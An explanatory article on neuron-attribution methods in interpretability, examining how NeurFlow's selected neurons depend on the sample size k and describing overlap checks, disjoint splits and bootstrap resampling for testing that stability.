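# Testing whether a neuron-attribution method depends on its sample size: overlap measures and what they show

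## How neuron attribution selects neurons, and where the sample size enters

Neuron attribution methods are interpretability methods that rank a neural network's internal units by how much each contributes to something the network computes. A researcher picks a target, such as the network's score for the class "bee", runs a set of inputs through the network, uses the results to give each unit an attribution score, and keeps the highest-scoring units. The researcher also chooses the sample size, which is the number of inputs used, and changing it can change which units are kept.

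Each layer of a neural network multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds up the products and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. A *neuron* is one unit of a layer, and its output on a given input is its *activation*. In convolutional networks, long the standard kind for images, a layer slides many small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations, one for each position. The whole grid, called a *feature map* or channel, counts as one neuron. In language models, "neuron" usually means a unit in the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each word or piece of a word separately.

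An attribution method gives each neuron an *importance score* for its contribution to the target, summed or averaged over the inputs. The τ (tau) neurons with the highest scores form the *selected set*. The *sample size*, k, is the number of inputs used to compute the scores. Many papers call the selected set the "top-k neurons", but here k always means the number of inputs.

### Why anyone wants a short list

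Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward neurons each, about 459,000 in all, which is too many for anyone to read through. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a small fraction of these neurons can account for the model's behaviour on some tasks. One task was subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences with a gradient-based method, kept the top scorers and froze all other neurons at their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly.

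A short list also lets people test an explanation of how the network works. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 high-scoring neurons and hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, one related to Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states instead.

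*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), the running example below, reports a similar case for images. An image classifier had wrongly labelled some photographs "bee". Some of the selected neurons responded to pink petals and others to green backgrounds. Masking either group changed the predictions drastically, and the label was no longer "bee". Masking random neurons had almost no effect. A developer can act on such a finding if the method has selected the right neurons.

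Neuron-attribution studies commonly score the neurons, select the top ones, then intervene on them to verify that they matter, a pattern that *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes as a template. Researchers have used it to look for neurons tied to social bias, to particular languages and to cultures. They rely on scores because switching off each neuron in turn and watching the output would take too much computation. Large language models typically contain millions of neurons, as *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, and each would need its own run on every input.

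### Integrated gradients

A substitute that takes less computation uses the gradient, the rate at which an output changes when a neuron's activation changes slightly. Multiplying the activation by this gradient gives a rough estimate of the neuron's contribution, and a single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all neurons.

The estimate fails where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises f from 0 to 1, and since x is the only variable, it must account for the whole rise. But f stops rising at x = 1, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero and the estimate for x is zero.

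Their remedy is *integrated gradients*. Instead of taking the gradient only at the actual input x, the method averages it along a straight line from a neutral *baseline input* x′ to x, then multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

F is the network's output, x_i is the i-th feature of the input (such as one pixel value), and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For images, the baseline can be a black picture. In the example above, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the correct answer. The attributions of all features always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called *completeness*.

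A computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, and they recommend checking the result against the completeness sum.

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) extended this idea from input features to neurons inside the network, under the name *conductance*. Arora and colleagues compare three of the several variants that now exist. These three differ partly in whether the network's input or the neuron's own activation varies along the path. NeurFlow's formula varies the activation.

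### NeurFlow's selection, step by step

Cao and colleagues presented NeurFlow at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They tested it on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, two convolutional networks trained to classify photographs. Its selection algorithm takes a target neuron *a* and returns the neurons of the preceding layer that contribute most to it.

The algorithm takes the images that the network assigns to one class and crops them into patches with a sliding window. The windows are 100%, 50% and 25% of the original dimensions, and neighbouring windows overlap by half. Small patches show edges and textures, while large ones show whole objects. If the percentages apply to each side of the image, one image yields 1 + 9 + 49 = 59 patches, so the full set of roughly 2,500 patches comes from only just over 40 images.

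The algorithm runs every patch through the network and keeps the k patches that activate neuron *a* most strongly. Cao and colleagues call this set the neuron's *concept* and write it V_a. With k = 50, the set contains about 2% of the patches. Because the patches overlap, several of the 50 may show the same petal.

**Scoring.** Each neuron s_i of the preceding layer then receives an importance score:

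$$T(a, s_i, V_a) = \sum_{v \in V_a}\;\sum_{x,\,y}\; x \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y\!\left(\frac{n}{N}x\right)}{\partial x}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

- x is an activation of s_i on the patch v, and y is an activation of the target *a*. Both neurons may be feature maps with many positions, which is why the second sum runs over x and y.
- The fraction n/N scales x up from near zero to its full value in N equal steps. The baseline is therefore an activation of zero, where s_i is silent.
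- The innermost sum, divided by N, is the average gradient of y along that path. Multiplied by x, it estimates how much s_i contributes to the target on this patch.
- The outermost sum adds up these contributions over all patches in V_a. This is where k enters the score.

**Selecting.** The algorithm ranks the neurons by the absolute value of T and keeps the top τ, which Cao and colleagues call *core concept neurons*. Because the algorithm sums the signed contributions before taking the absolute value, a neuron that raises the target on half of the patches and lowers it equally on the other half scores zero, however strongly it influences each patch.

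The defaults are k = 50, τ = 16 and N = 50. Although k and N have the same default, they are unrelated. N is the number of points on the path for a single patch, so a larger N only makes the estimate for that patch more exact. A larger k adds more patches, which changes the quantity being estimated.

Cao and colleagues define the core concept neurons as the set of at most τ neurons whose removal would leave the fewest of the original k patches among the target's top patches. Finding that set exactly would mean trying every combination, and a layer of 1,024 neurons has more than 10³⁴ sets of 16, so the method uses the ranking as a shortcut. Because k is in the definition as well as the shortcut, even an exact search would depend on it.

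NeurFlow repeats this procedure layer by layer, starting with the output neuron for the class. It selects the most important neurons one layer down, then makes each of those a target in turn, with a fresh set of k patches. If changing k replaces one selected neuron with another near the output, the algorithm explores a different branch below it. Later steps group and label the selected neurons.

### A toy example

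Suppose the preceding layer has four neurons, A to D, and the pool has four patches. The patches are ordered from strongest to weakest activation of the target, and each entry is the contribution that integrated gradients assigns to a neuron on a patch.

| Neuron | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

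For a given k, each row's importance score is the sum of its first k entries. With τ = 2, the selection runs as follows.

| k | A | B | C | D | Selected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | A, B |
| 2 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 2 | A, B |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 7 | 3 | A, B |
| 4 | 19 | 8 | 12 | 4 | A, C |

The method selects A and B at k = 2, but A and C at k = 4. Averaging instead of summing would select the same neurons at each k, because dividing every score in a row of the table by the same k doesn't change their order.

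The patches enter in a fixed order, so a second run would give the same table. C moves up because it contributes most on patches that activate the target less strongly, and those enter only as k grows. This change cannot be predicted from the selected set alone, which stays the same from k = 1 to k = 3 while B's lead over C shrinks from three points to one. Adding one more patch then replaces half of the set.

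### Other ways for the sample to enter

Work on language models also involves a choice of sample size, but it enters the method differently. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by the difference in a neuron's activation between two contrasting prompts and sums the scores over all examples of a task. The sample size is the number of examples written or collected for the task. The method doesn't select the inputs that most activate a target, so a larger sample adds more examples of the same kind, whereas in NeurFlow it adds inputs that activate the target less strongly.

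*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) counts how often each neuron ranks near the top instead of summing its contributions. The method ranks Llama 3's neurons by integrated gradients separately for each sample, then keeps the neurons in each layer that are most often among the top-ranked within a grammatical category. If we count the top two neurons of each patch in the toy example, A and B have two appearances each at k = 2. At k = 4, A has four, and B and C have two each. The contributions are the same as in the first table, but counting does not determine which neuron comes second at k = 4.

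### Why an arbitrary k is a problem

Changing k changes the question. Someone who wants to know which neurons drive the target on its two strongest patches should set k = 2, and B belongs on that list. But few readers of an attribution study have such a specific question in mind. They want to know which neurons are important to the target regardless of k, and they will treat the list as a fact about the network.

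*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) argued that when a method highlights the important pixels of an image, its explanation should not change with arbitrary choices of setting. The paper examined seven such methods and found many of them highly sensitive to these choices. One of the seven, SmoothGrad, averages gradients over noisy copies of a single image, so its sample size is the number of copies, not the number of different inputs. Raising that number from 50 to as much as 800 changed the maps more for ordinary classifiers than for classifiers trained to withstand noise. Accuracy scores averaged over a whole dataset, the usual quality check, hardly reflected how sensitive individual explanations were.

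Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reach a similar position on circuits, the small sub-networks that researchers extract from language models. They score connections between components rather than single neurons, but they also compute scores on each input, combine them over a dataset and apply a cutoff. They write that a circuit is "not solely a product of the model". It also depends on the data and the settings, and the cutoff can turn small changes in the scores into large differences in the resulting circuit.

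In the toy example, A is selected at every k, so its place depends only on the contributions. Second place goes to B or C depending on k, which the researcher chose. If that choice was arbitrary, this part of the explanation describes the setting rather than the network. Cao and colleagues tried ten other values of k and concluded that NeurFlow's results do not depend on it.

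## Setting up the overlap check

An overlap check runs an attribution method at several values of one setting and compares the sets of neurons it selects. The *overlap* of two sets, written r, is the number of neurons they share. When each set contains τ = 16 neurons, r ranges from 0 for sets with no neurons in common to 16 for identical sets.

For a sample size such as k, the procedure runs as follows:

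1. Work out what the setting does, including every place where it enters the method.
2. Choose the range of values to try.
3. Choose the baseline setting, the value to compare all the others with.
4. Fix everything else: the network, the pool of inputs, the size of the selected set and the method's other settings.
5. Draw the target neurons at random.
6. Compute the selected set for every target at every value.
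7. Record the overlap for each target separately, and only then take the average.

### NeurFlow's test

Cao and colleagues report such a check in an appendix. They compared the default, k = 50, with ten values between 30 and 190, keeping τ at 16 and using 50 random target neurons. Their table gives the average number of neurons, out of 16, that each value of k shares with the default.

| k | GoogLeNet | ResNet50 |
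|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| 40 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| 50 (baseline) | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 60 | 15.5 | 15.6 |
| 70 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| 90 | 15.3 | 14.7 |
| 110 | 15.0 | 14.5 |
| 130 | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| 150 | 14.9 | 14.1 |
| 170 | 14.9 | 14.0 |
| 190 | 14.9 | 14.0 |

The row for k = 50 compares each set with itself, so the overlap must be 16. The lowest average overlap is 14.0, or 87.5% of the selected set, for ResNet50 at the two largest values of k. Cao and colleagues conclude that their algorithm's results are "independent of the choice of k", but in the main text they call NeurFlow's performance "relatively insensitive" to k. The second wording fits the table better, since ResNet50's overlap falls from 15.6 at k = 60 to 14.0 at k = 170.

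### What to vary and what to hold fixed

Besides computing importance scores, NeurFlow clusters the k patches by how they activate the preceding layer. For each cluster, it then computes the connection strength between each selected neuron and the target. The overlap check covers only the selected neurons. At k = 190 the method could select the same 16 neurons as at k = 50 and still produce different clusters and connection strengths, which would change the finished diagram of the network. Showing that k has no effect on NeurFlow's output as a whole would require comparing the clusters and connection strengths too.

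The range should include the values that another researcher might reasonably have chosen, and preferably extend far enough for the selected set to change clearly. In the toy example above, a check that stopped at k = 3 would have found perfect overlap. In NeurFlow's pool, the values from 30 to 190 cover the top 1.2% to 7.6% of the patches. Cao and colleagues did not try very small values, such as 5 or 10, or values large enough to include patches that activate the target only moderately.

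*RACE* (2026), a study of neurons in language models, tests a wider range of sample sizes. It scores neurons on between 10 and 378 examples from MBPP+, a collection of programming problems, and compares each selected set with the one from all 378 using the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For the top 1% of feed-forward neurons, the index was 0.58 with 10 problems, 0.82 with 100, and above 0.89 with 200 or more. These figures show roughly where the sample becomes too small. NeurFlow's table doesn't show such a point, because none of the values tested changed the selected set very much.

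Choosing target neurons at random keeps researchers from picking ones that happen to be stable. A target's layer may also matter. Cao and colleagues found that neurons in lower layers often respond to small patches and those in higher layers to large ones, so the effect of adding patches may vary by layer. Their description of the overlap check doesn't say which layers or classes the 50 neurons came from. In other experiments they spread the targets out, taking five from each of ten classes in one and 100 across ten convolutional layers in another. An overlap check could also spread its targets across layers and report an average for each layer.

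The overlaps of individual targets matter because an average can hide a few bad cases. An average of 14.0 over 50 targets could mean that every target keeps 14 of its 16 neurons. It could also mean that 45 targets keep 15 and the other five keep only 5, so that most of the selected neurons would depend on the setting for one target in ten. A histogram, or even the lowest overlap alone, would distinguish the two cases.

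### Adding precision or changing the question

Some settings only affect how exactly a method estimates a fixed quantity. Suppose a neuron's importance score is meant to be its average contribution over all inputs from some distribution P. A researcher who scores m random inputs gets the estimate

$$\hat{S}_m = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(v_j), \qquad v_j \sim P$$

where f(v) is the neuron's contribution on input v. The expected value of this estimate is the same for every m. With independent draws, the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so four times as many inputs halve it. In this case m is a *precision setting*.

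NeurFlow's score, divided by k to make it an average, looks similar:

$$S(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in V_a(k)} f(v)$$

Here V_a(k) is the concept V_a for a given k. Once the pool of patches is fixed, nothing in this formula is random, so each k has its own exact score, and the scores for k = 50 and k = 190 can differ without any computational error. I call k a *defining setting* because it determines which patches count as the target's concept, and the score measures contributions to that concept. Cao and colleagues list this definition among NeurFlow's limitations. They note that using the top patches is common practice, but that other researchers include a wider range of activations.

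One way to tell the two kinds of setting apart is to ask whether someone with unlimited computing power would choose the largest possible value. They would for N, the number of points on the integrated-gradients path, but not for k, because at k = 2,500 the "concept" would contain every patch in the pool, including those the target hardly responds to.

The right response to a change in the selected set depends on which kind of setting caused it. If it was a precision setting, the remedy is to use the larger sample, which is more trustworthy. If it was a defining setting, both sets may be correct answers to different questions, and more computation won't show which one to report. The researcher then has to justify the choice or show results for several values of the setting.

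*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests a setting that affects only how precisely a quantity is estimated. The paper checks metrics for judging descriptions of neurons, and part of the check uses a random quantity that its equations define as an expectation. To save computation, most of the experiments draw this quantity only once per neuron. Repeating the test with 3, 10 and 100 draws did not change which metrics passed, though some of the underlying figures changed. On one test, the result for the metric called precision fell from 47% with one draw to 39% with 100. The paper suggests that the verdicts held because they already average over hundreds or thousands of neurons. There is no such averaging when a method selects a set of neurons for a single target.

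Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) varied a defining setting other than NeurFlow's k in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They study *Rosetta Neurons*, which respond to inputs in much the same way in independently trained networks. They had an AI model judge whether each neuron responds to one coherent visual feature, based on the images that activate it most strongly, and varied the number of images from 2 to 50. The model judged fewer neurons coherent as it saw more images, although the rate began to level off at around 20. Rosetta Neurons had a higher rate than other neurons at every value. The comparison between the two groups was therefore stable, even though each group's percentage depended on the number of images.

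The kind of input can also be a defining setting. Dravid and colleagues identified Rosetta Neurons once with real photographs and once with images from a generative model. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated images yielded about 93% as many Rosetta Neurons as the real ones, but the two sets of neurons had a Jaccard index of only about 0.8. Two sets can therefore be similar in size but differ in membership. A larger sample of generated images would not necessarily close that gap, because it would still contain no real photographs.

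### Testing the two effects separately

A method can have both kinds of setting, and changing them together makes the result hard to interpret. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, tested them one at a time. Their attribution score for neuron i is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{N}} \frac{\lVert \mu_x - \mu_x^{(i)} \rVert}{\lVert \mu_x \rVert}$$

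The *centroid* μ_x summarises how part of the network responds to small changes in its input near x. It is the sum of the gradients of all that part's outputs. The vector μ_x^{(i)} is the centroid after neuron i is altered, so the score measures how much the alteration changes the network's local behaviour, relative to the size of the original centroid. The average is over the neighbourhood 𝒩, which contains all points within a chosen distance of the input under study.

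That distance is a defining setting because it determines how local the explanation is. A neighbourhood contains infinitely many points, so the researchers average over a random sample of 256, and the size of this sample is a precision setting.

Walker and colleagues ran their tests on GPT2-Large, an older language model, with a prompt about picking fruit that should continue with "an apple". They looked at the 31st layer, where earlier work had found that neuron 892 was responsible for predicting "an". When they repeatedly drew the 256 points from the same neighbourhood, the neurons' scores varied little, so sampling noise was small. They then changed the size of the neighbourhood, and neuron 892's percentile rank within the layer remained stable.

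The repeated draws gave the researchers a measure of how much a score varies from sampling alone, so they could attribute any larger change under a different radius to the radius itself. But this test is narrower than an overlap check because it follows only neuron 892, which they already knew to be important. That neuron could keep its rank while most of the other top neurons changed.

The same separation would be useful for NeurFlow, where the effect of k depends on the size of the pool. In a pool of 25,000 patches, k = 50 would select the top 0.2% instead of the top 2%, a much stricter definition of the concept. A researcher could measure sampling noise by keeping k at 2% of the pool and repeating the analysis on different images of the same class, then measure the effect of the definition by keeping the images and varying the percentage. Cao and colleagues ran only the second test. Their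 table therefore can't show whether losing two neurons at k = 190 is a lot, since a new set of images at k = 50 might replace just as many.

### Choosing what to compare with

For a precision setting, the best baseline is the largest sample available, because it gives the most exact estimate. *RACE* uses its full set of 378 problems this way, although the smaller samples are all part of that set, which raises the overlap. For a defining setting, no value has this advantage. Cao and colleagues used the default, k = 50, as their baseline, which makes sense because their other results rely on it. Their table shows how many neurons would have been different if they had picked another k from the start.

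A fixed baseline is less helpful to someone still deciding how much data to collect, so Dravid and colleagues compared each sample with the next smaller one. For a pair of language models, they increased the amount of text from a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) to 100 million. The set of Rosetta Neurons became increasingly stable, and they chose 10 million tokens as a compromise between stability and the amount of computation. For a pair of vision models, they went from a single image to 50,000, by which point the number of Rosetta Neurons had levelled off and the overlap between successive sets was close to 1.

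Small changes can add up when each set is compared only with its neighbour. Suppose τ = 16 and each of ten successive increases in sample size replaces one neuron. Neighbouring sets would always share 15 of their 16 neurons, but the first and last sets might share only six. The steps should also be large, such as a doubling or a factor of ten, because an increase from 10 million tokens to 11 million would change the set very little even if it were far from settled.

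Comparing all pairs avoids having to choose a reference point. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) does this for three ways of altering a prompt to find the neurons behind a language model's behaviour, which have no natural order: scrambling the prompt's tokens, using a topic-matched prompt, and replacing safety-related words with a blank. Each alteration yields a set of 50 neurons. The scrambled-token set shares 36 neurons with the topic-matched set and 32 with the blanked-word set, and the latter two share 31. The paper cites these overlaps as confirmation that the core signal is robust.

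Reporting the overlap for every pair of values would be just as easy for a numerical setting. Eleven values of k make 55 pairs, compared with ten against a fixed baseline, but the extra comparisons need no further runs of the network. Given the eleven selected sets for a target, a computer can count the neurons each pair shares in almost no time.

### A bound for the missing pairs

When a paper reports only comparisons with a baseline, readers can still work out limits for the other pairs. Let B be the selected set at the baseline, and A and C the sets at two other values, all with τ members. Then

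$$r(A,C) \;\ge\; r(A,B) + r(B,C) - \tau$$

This is because, of the τ neurons in B, r(A,B) are also in A and r(B,C) are also in C. If r(A,B) + r(B,C) is greater than τ, these two groups must share at least r(A,B) + r(B,C) − τ neurons, and every shared neuron is in both A and C.

With τ = 16, suppose that A contains 15 of the neurons in the baseline B and C contains 14. In the worst case, the neuron missing from A is not one of the two missing from C, so A and C still share 13 of B's neurons.

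The inequality also holds for averages, provided that they cover the same targets. For ResNet50, the table's averages at k = 30 and k = 190, the two ends of the tested range, give a lower bound of 14.9 + 14.0 − 16 = 12.9. The average overlap between these two settings could therefore be as low as 12.9 out of 16, which is lower than any figure in the table. For GoogLeNet, the bound is 15.0 + 14.9 − 16 = 13.9.

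The overlap between A and C also has an upper limit. At least r(A,B) − r(B,C) members of B are in A but not in C, so A and C can share at most τ minus that difference. For ResNet50 this gives 16 − 0.9 = 15.1, so the unreported average must lie between 12.9 and 15.1, apart from rounding.

The lower end of that range is plausible for NeurFlow. As k grows, neurons that contribute mainly on the strongest patches, like B in the toy example, should drop out, and neurons like C should replace them. To the extent that contributions follow this pattern, the sets at the smallest and largest k lose different members of the baseline set, which is the worst case in the bound. Because the baseline k lies between these two values, each set overlaps more with the baseline set than with the other.

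The bound is less informative when the overlaps are lower. The two comparisons with scrambling in *Perturbation Probing* imply only that the third overlap is at least 36 + 32 − 50 = 18 and at most 46. The actual figure is 31. When the two known overlaps average half of τ or less, the lower bound is zero or negative, so it rules nothing out.

Pairwise overlaps also don't determine how many neurons appear in every set. The three alterations in *Perturbation Probing* could have as few as 18 neurons in common, or as many as 31. For NeurFlow the uncertainty is larger because there are eleven sets. On ResNet50, the average numbers of baseline neurons dropped at the ten other values of k add up to 13.0. If each value dropped different neurons, only 3.0 of the 16 in the baseline set would appear in every set. The real number is probably much higher, since neighbouring values of k are likely to drop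 the same neurons, but it can't exceed 14.0. Anyone who has the selected sets can count the neurons common to all of them and report the number alongside the table.

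## Nested, disjoint and resampled inputs

NeurFlow's table compares the default k = 50 with ten other values. The samples are *nested* (every larger one contains every smaller one), so these are not ten separate tests. The 30 patches that activate a target most strongly are also among its top 50, and those 50 are among its top 190. Some of the agreement between the selected sets comes from this shared data.

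### How much two samples share

Let c_j be a neuron's contribution on the patch that ranks j-th by how strongly it activates the target. Then

$$T_{190} = T_{50} + \sum_{j=51}^{190} c_j$$

Raising k from 50 to 190 adds the contributions of 140 patches to the old score. The original 50 patches make up 26% of the larger sample. Lowering k from 50 to 30 drops 20 patches and keeps 60% of the sample. If one unusual patch inflates a neuron's score, it does so at every k that includes the patch, so comparing those values of k won't reveal the inflation.

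Nested samples can select several of the same neurons even when no neuron matters more than any other. Suppose a layer has 1,024 neurons with no real connection to the target, and their contributions are random noise around zero, independent from patch to patch. Two separate samples would select sets of 16 neurons that share only a quarter of a neuron on average. In nested samples of sizes k₁ < k₂, a neuron's two scores have a correlation of √(k₁/k₂), which is 0.51 for 50 and 190. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the set at k = 50 would share about two neurons with the set at k = 190, five with the set at k = 30, and nine with the set at k = 60.

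NeurFlow's averages, between 14.0 and 15.6 out of 16, are much higher than this, so nesting alone probably doesn't explain them, especially at k = 190. But nesting does make the values of k closest to 50 the least informative in the table.

The calculation assumes independent patches, but NeurFlow's patches are overlapping crops from roughly 42 photographs. The top 190 must include at least four or five patches per photograph on average.

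Survey statisticians have a standard correction for such clusters. If each photograph supplies b patches, and contributions from the same photograph have a correlation of ρ, then k patches are worth only

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (b-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With b = 4.5 and a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), 190 patches carry about as much information as 70 independent ones. An honest resampling test has to draw whole photographs, because drawing patches would put crops of one picture in both samples.

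### Nested subsets of coding problems

The stability test in *RACE*, run on the small language model Qwen3-4B, also uses nested subsets, so each larger subset of the 378 programming problems contains all the smaller ones. Each selection consists of the top 1%, 5% or 10% of neurons in each layer, ranked separately for the feed-forward part and for attention, the part of a layer that moves information between words. The table gives the average Jaccard index between the neurons selected using each subset and those selected using all 378 problems.

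| Problems | Top 1%, feed-forward | Top 1%, attention | Top 5%, feed-forward | Top 5%, attention | Top 10%, feed-forward | Top 10%, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
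| 378 (all) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row compares the full set with itself, so any deterministic method scores 1 there, even if its ranking is worthless. The scores in the rows above approach 1 partly because the subsets share data with the full set. The 300-problem subset contains 79% of it.

A little algebra shows how much this helps. Suppose that a neuron's score is its average over problems, and that its values on single problems have variance σ². Let S_m be the score from a random subset of m problems and S_M the score from all M. Because S_M already contains S_m,

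$$\operatorname{Var}(S_m - S_M) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{M}\right)$$

This falls to zero at m = M. For two separate samples of n problems each, the variance of the difference is 2σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the size at which two separate samples would differ as little as the nested ones. For m = 300 and M = 378, that size is about 2,900 problems each, so the bottom of the table looks like the result of a much larger study.

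The same formula can be used to estimate roughly how well the result would replicate. Two new samples of 378 problems should agree about as well as a subset of M/3 = 126 problems agrees with the full set. For the top 1% of feed-forward neurons, the index should therefore be a little above 0.82. Two separate samples of 100 problems are equivalent to a subset of m = 44, so their index should be about 0.7, compared with the table's 0.82 for a 100-problem subset and the full set. These are only estimates, because the method's score is an average minus a margin for uncertainty and the table comes from a single random ordering of the problems.

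The method also counts each generated token as an observation, so 378 problems give 98,560 observations, or about 260 per problem. Tokens from the same solution are related, which may be why ten problems, with about 2,600 observations, gave an index of only 0.58. The uncertainty margin is calculated as if the tokens were independent, so it is probably too small.

*RACE* includes another test whose result isn't fixed in advance when all 378 problems are used. For each sample size, the test switches off the top 1% of feed-forward neurons, after excluding those that also rank high on general text, and measures how much more this harms coding than other abilities. The result fluctuated for small and medium samples and was best with all 378 problems. The curve therefore doesn't clearly show that 378 problems are enough, whereas the overlap table suggests that the selection has almost settled by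 200.

Changing the method's statistical assumptions while keeping the problems fixed had much less effect. The index for the top 1% stayed at 0.98 or above across a wide range of assumptions. This test does not measure sampling error, because the inputs never change.

### Disjoint halves

The most direct remedy is to split the inputs into two disjoint halves, run the whole analysis on each, and compare the two sets of selected neurons. Chance features of one half can't affect the selection made from the other, so if the sets still agree, the agreement comes from the network and from the general characteristics that the two halves share.

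For NeurFlow, a researcher would divide the 42 or so photographs into two groups of 21. Each group would yield about 1,250 patches, and k = 25 would keep the definition of the concept at the top 2%. The split needs little extra computation, but it measures the stability of a study half the size, and the full study should be more stable. With 42 more photographs of the same class, the researcher could compare two full-sized pools instead.

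A single split can also look good by chance. Averaging over several random splits gives a more reliable estimate, although the splits reuse the same photographs and so are not independent.

An example from outside neuron selection shows that the comparison matters as much as the split. To measure how different two images look to people, Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, took a vision network with 384 feature directions, estimated how strongly its output responds to changes along each one, and kept the 64 to which it responds most. Like neuron attribution, this method averages over a sample, in this case 100 photographs, then ranks the results and applies a cut-off.

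To test the selection, Saini and colleagues split the photographs into disjoint halves of 50 and repeated the fit twice on each half. They measured overlap on a scale where identical selections score 1 and random ones average 0.167. The four results were between 0.935 and 0.963. But each result compares the fit on one half with the fit on all the photographs, so the samples are nested.

For scores that are simple averages, it is easy to see what is lost. With equal halves A and B, the full score is (S_A + S_B)/2, and therefore

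$$S_A - S_{\text{full}} = \frac{S_A - S_B}{2}$$

Comparing one half with the whole shows only half of the disagreement between the halves. For the vision network, the reported figures still give a lower bound on the missing overlap between the halves. The distance between two selections of this kind is proportional to √(1 − overlap) and obeys the triangle inequality, so the lowest figures for the two halves, 0.935 and 0.943, imply that the halves overlap by at least 0.76. An overlap of 0.76 would still be far above the random level, but it is less impressive than 0.96.

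Saini and colleagues also refitted the selection with new random crops and other new random draws, which gave an overlap of 0.962. Some of the difference between using half the photographs and using all of them may therefore come from the crops rather than the photographs. Changing the target from the final output to the response of the next layer had a much larger effect, reducing the overlap to 0.510.

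### Repeated random draws

Comparing disjoint halves measures stability at only one sample size. To measure how stability changes with sample size, a researcher can draw many random samples at each size and compare samples of the same size. Twenty samples give 190 pairs, enough to show the spread as well as the average. *RACE* has one subset at each size, so its table can't show whether another ten problems would have given 0.45 or 0.70.

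Random draws from a limited pool still overlap. Two samples of m inputs from a pool of M share a fraction m/M of their inputs on average. With a pool of 378 problems, two samples of 50 share about 13%, two of 100 share 26%, and two of 300 share 79%. The results are most trustworthy when the samples are small compared with the pool, so the method works best for showing that a small sample is good enough and can't show that the full pool is.

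When a score is a sum or an average over inputs, researchers do not have to rescore the inputs for every draw. They can store each input's contribution once and add up different subsets. In *RACE*, scoring all 378 problems took just under ten minutes on one graphics card, so scoring 100 full-sized samples from scratch would take more than 16 hours. But the method uses only a count, a sum and a sum of squares for each neuron, and researchers can save these for every problem. For about half a million neurons, that takes roughly 1.5 gigabytes, after which new samples require only arithmetic.

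### The bootstrap

The *bootstrap* estimates how much a result would vary between samples of the full size when only one such sample exists. For a neuron-attribution method, it works as follows:

1. List the independent inputs, such as photographs or programming problems. Let M be their number.
2. Draw M inputs from the list at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some inputs will appear several times and others not at all.
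3. Run the whole analysis on this new sample. For NeurFlow that includes choosing the top k patches again.
4. Record the selected set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 100 times or more.
6. Compare the selected sets in pairs, and count how often each neuron appears in them.

A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original inputs, some of them more than once. Two such samples share about 40% of the original inputs, but for average scores the repeated inputs offset the nesting problem that this overlap would otherwise cause. The difference between two bootstrap averages has a variance of about 2σ²/M, the same as for two new samples of M inputs.

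The selected sets can still overlap too much, because every bootstrap sample comes from the same original data and any accident in those data tends to reappear in all of them. In the layer of 1,024 meaningless neurons, a neuron's scores in two bootstrap samples would have a correlation of 0.5. The two selected sets would share about two neurons out of 16, eight times as many as with separate data. Disjoint halves are better for detecting selections that reflect such accidents, while the bootstrap is better for judging how much the selection varies at the full sample size.

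Bootstrapping poses a further difficulty for NeurFlow, which uses only the patches that activate the target most strongly. A bootstrap pool can't contain a stronger patch than the original pool, and a photograph drawn more than once contributes duplicate patches. With very small k, patches from a single photograph could make up much of the concept. At k = 50 the problem should be milder, although that depends on how many photographs supply the top patches.

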